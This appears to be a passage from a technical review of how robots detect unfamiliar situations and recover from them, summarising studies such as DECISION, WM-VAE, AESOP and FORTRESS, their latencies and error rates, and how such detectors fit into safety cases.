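| Blocked, with a way out nearby | 15 | 11 | – |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | 17 | 11 | 14 |
| Goal that the robot cannot reach | – | – | 19 |

Across all four kinds of failure, DECISION succeeded in 71 of 80 trials with the heat map and 57 with random responses. The heat map helped most with sudden obstacles. Both versions detected 18 of the 20, but random responses dealt with only 11 of those 18. For blocked paths, DECISION succeeded 15 times with the heat map and 11 times with random responses, a difference that could be chance. Some of the blocked-path failures came from false bright spots on the heat map, which steered the robot back into the place it needed to leave. Wang and colleagues suggest adding memory or smoothing the heat map over time.

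Every trial contained a failure, so the table gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary driving. Retraining the controller harmed ordinary driving only slightly, if at all. DECISION's success rate stayed at 90% on one ordinary task and fell from 90% to 80% on another. In a longer demonstration, the robot freed itself from clutter and a corner, turned away from a railing, and completed a 300-metre route through an indoor plaza and a park without help.

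### Avoiding unfamiliar outcomes in advance

A planner can also use reconstruction error before the robot moves. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) presents such a planner, WM-VAE, for simulated robot arms. It relies on a world model, a network that predicts the result of an action. World models become unreliable on actions unlike their training data, and each prediction feeds into the next, so a small error can grow over a long plan.

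DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of images, first turns the camera image into a grid of features. The world model predicts how these features will change after each action. A VAE trained on features from the same images then reconstructs every predicted state, and the planner adds up the errors:

L = L_g + w · Σᵢ L_r(zᵢ)

L_g is the squared difference between the final predicted state and the goal, L_r(zᵢ) is the reconstruction error of predicted state zᵢ, and w sets how much familiarity counts. If w is 0.25, a plan with an L_g of 0.2 and reconstruction errors that add up to 1.5 scores 0.575. A plan with an L_g of 0.4 and errors that add up to 0.3 scores 0.475, so the robot chooses it because its score is lower.

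The planner draws many action sequences at random, keeps those that score best and draws new ones similar to them, repeating this until the sequences converge. It has no alarm or threshold. Because it rejects a doubtful plan before the arm moves, it needs no stopping distance either.

Jing and Boularias tested three tasks: pushing a pile of small particles, pushing a rope, and picking up and placing a cloth. They deliberately limited the training sets to 100 to 1,000 recorded sequences per task. The table shows how far the objects ended up from the goal arrangement, averaged over five scenes. A weight of zero gives the original planner, DINO-WM.

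| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

With the best weight for each task, the distance fell by 7% for particles, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. These headline results overstate the improvement somewhat, because the weights appear to have been chosen for their performance on the test scenes. A single weight of 0.25 still improved all three tasks, by 7%, 18% and 42%. A weight of 0.125 made the particle task worse. The cloth results jump up and down as the weight rises, which suggests that five scenes are too few for precise comparisons.

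The VAE scores the state that the world model predicts, which may differ from the state that follows. If the world model wrongly predicts that a strange object will behave like a familiar one, the predicted state may have a low error and the planner will accept it. If every available plan leads somewhere unfamiliar, the penalty is similar for all of them and barely changes their ranking. A mobile robot with this planner would therefore still need a fallback. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against new states, including harmless ones.

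### Asking a language model whether it matters

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system in which a fast detector raises the alarm and a slower language model classifies the unfamiliar thing as dangerous or harmless. In one flight, a drone was about to land on a red box when its detector reacted to an unfamiliar object, a keyboard on the ground. The drone slowed down, the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone sped up again towards the box.

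AESOP computes its novelty score from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) rather than from reconstruction error. An object detector lists what the camera shows, and a small language model turns this description into an embedding. The score depends on how closely the embedding matches those from earlier flights. Sinha and colleagues say any score would do if the robot can compute it within one time step, so an autoencoder could raise the alarm instead, though they did not test one.

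The difficulty is what to do while waiting for the answer. The drone always has plans for reaching several recovery areas, such as a second landing box. The planner requires these plans to share their first K time steps:

uᵢ(t + k) = uⱼ(t + k), for all recovery plans i and j and k = 0, …, K

Here u is the control command at each step. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part, so it can still reach every one of those areas when the language model's answer arrives. In practice it usually slows down. Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone will reach the area the language model chooses within a fixed time. The proof assumes an accurate model of the drone's motion, areas where the drone can safely remain, and an answer within K steps. It does not cover cases where the language model chooses the wrong area.

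In 500 simulated flights with a dangerous anomaly, the drone reached the chosen area every time. A planner that kept recovery plans but did not account for the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that started planning only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. The simulation assumed a delay of at most 1.5 seconds. On the real drone, queries to GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average. The researchers set the limit at 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of 500 test queries. About one query in 20 would exceed that limit and violate the proof's assumption, although none did in their flights. They also limited the drone's speed to 1 m/s.

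GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 but took 18.9 seconds. In written scenarios for an air taxi, with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 missed 11% of dangerous anomalies and intervened on 10% of harmless ones, while GPT-3.5 missed 18% and intervened on 28%. In simpler warehouse scenarios, GPT-4 made no mistakes, while GPT-3.5 caught every dangerous anomaly but also intervened on 52% of the harmless ones. Current models would probably do better, but these results show that the choice of model affects both speed and safety.

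The language model can dismiss alarms but can't catch hazards that the detector misses, because it receives only the scenes that the detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 95% of hazards and 5% of harmless scenes, and GPT-4 has the same error rates as in the air-taxi scenarios. If the two err independently, unnecessary interventions fall to 0.5% of harmless scenes, but the combined system catches only about 85% of hazards.

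Even a detector based on a large pretrained network can react to harmless changes. When Sinha and colleagues removed certain simulated driving routes from the stored examples, a detector that used image embeddings flagged 57% of normal scenes, up from 5%. When the detector instead used text embeddings of the objects listed in each scene, from the larger model Mistral, the rate rose only from 5% to 19%, because a list of objects contains little about how the road looks. However, those lists were correct. With lists from a real object detector, which often misread the simulated images, the text-based detector's accuracy was at best 70%.

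### Doing the slow work before the alarm

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) moved the slow reasoning to before an alarm. Their system, FORTRESS, relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm and does not use reconstruction error. During normal flight, one model marks possible landing places in the camera image, another lists dangers the drone might meet, such as "near human" or "high temperature", and the system stores both.

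After an alarm, the robot converts a description of the objects near each point into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of the listed dangers. A point counts as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than nearly all known safe descriptions are. The robot can therefore treat a person or a ladder alone as safe but a person standing on a ladder as a hazard. A planner then looks for a path around the unsafe points to a landing place.

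The table compares the average delays in the two studies and how far a vehicle at 4 m/s would travel in that time.

| Step | Time | Distance at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP: detect objects and compute a small text embedding | 0.053 s | 0.2 m |
| AESOP: ask GPT-3.5 | 3.10 s | 12.4 m |
| AESOP: ask GPT-4 | 18.88 s | 75.5 m |
| FORTRESS, before the alarm: mark landing places | 5.82 s | – |
| FORTRESS, before the alarm: list dangers | 3.68–15.65 s | – |
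| FORTRESS, after the alarm: check safety and plan a path | 1.29 s | 5.2 m |

A drone can hover for 1.29 seconds, but a fast car would need a safe way to keep moving.

The best version of the safety check missed 18% of unsafe scenes and flagged 2% of safe ones when tested on descriptions that a four-legged robot collected on a building site. The result depended heavily on the embedding model. The one that had done best on road scenes missed 49% of the unsafe scenes here. The reasoning model o4-mini, when asked directly, missed none, but it flagged 30% of the safe scenes and took 2.68 seconds instead of 0.011.

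In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS planned a safe landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. An adapted version of AESOP sometimes planned paths close to fire engines or rooftop parties. A planner that kept 4 m away from every object often found no path. FORTRESS keeps a fixed distance from each hazard. Ganai and colleagues list moving obstacles and wind as problems for later work.

Driving slowly can also compensate for a slow model. The robot in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) drives at no more than 0.35 m/s because its model takes about three seconds per answer. At that speed it needs 11.4 seconds to cover 4 m, enough time for three answers. The researchers assume that each answer detects a hazard at least 75% of the time. If the answers were independent, all three would miss it at most 1.6% of the time, but three views of the same object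 are unlikely to be independent.

### What an alarm adds to a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how detectors of unfamiliar input can support this argument.

The evidence covers only the conditions engineers specified in advance, such as a maximum amount of rain. During operation, a detector can warn that the robot may have left those conditions. Before deployment, the same detector can reveal gaps in the training data, and its results can be part of the release test for the software. Repeated alarms after deployment may mean the environment has changed. Engineers then have to revise the safety case and may have to retrain both the controller and the detector.

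Hodge and colleagues want measurable requirements for a detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than a demand for "a robust OOD detector". They also want engineers to decide in advance how the system will respond to each alert.

They too distinguish unfamiliar conditions from unsafe ones, but add that the safety case cannot guarantee safety in unfamiliar conditions, so an engineer has reason to be cautious even when the controller might cope. They also criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A detector that works 99% of the time can still lead to serious accidents in the remaining 1%. For safety-critical uses, they consider a low rate of missed hazards more important than a high AUC, but note that too many false alarms slow the system down and make operators distrust it.

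The review found that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer consider the worst case. At 4 m/s, the car stops in 2.4 m with an average delay of 0.1 seconds. If the detector occasionally takes one second, the car needs 6 m, and its speed limit has to allow for that distance.
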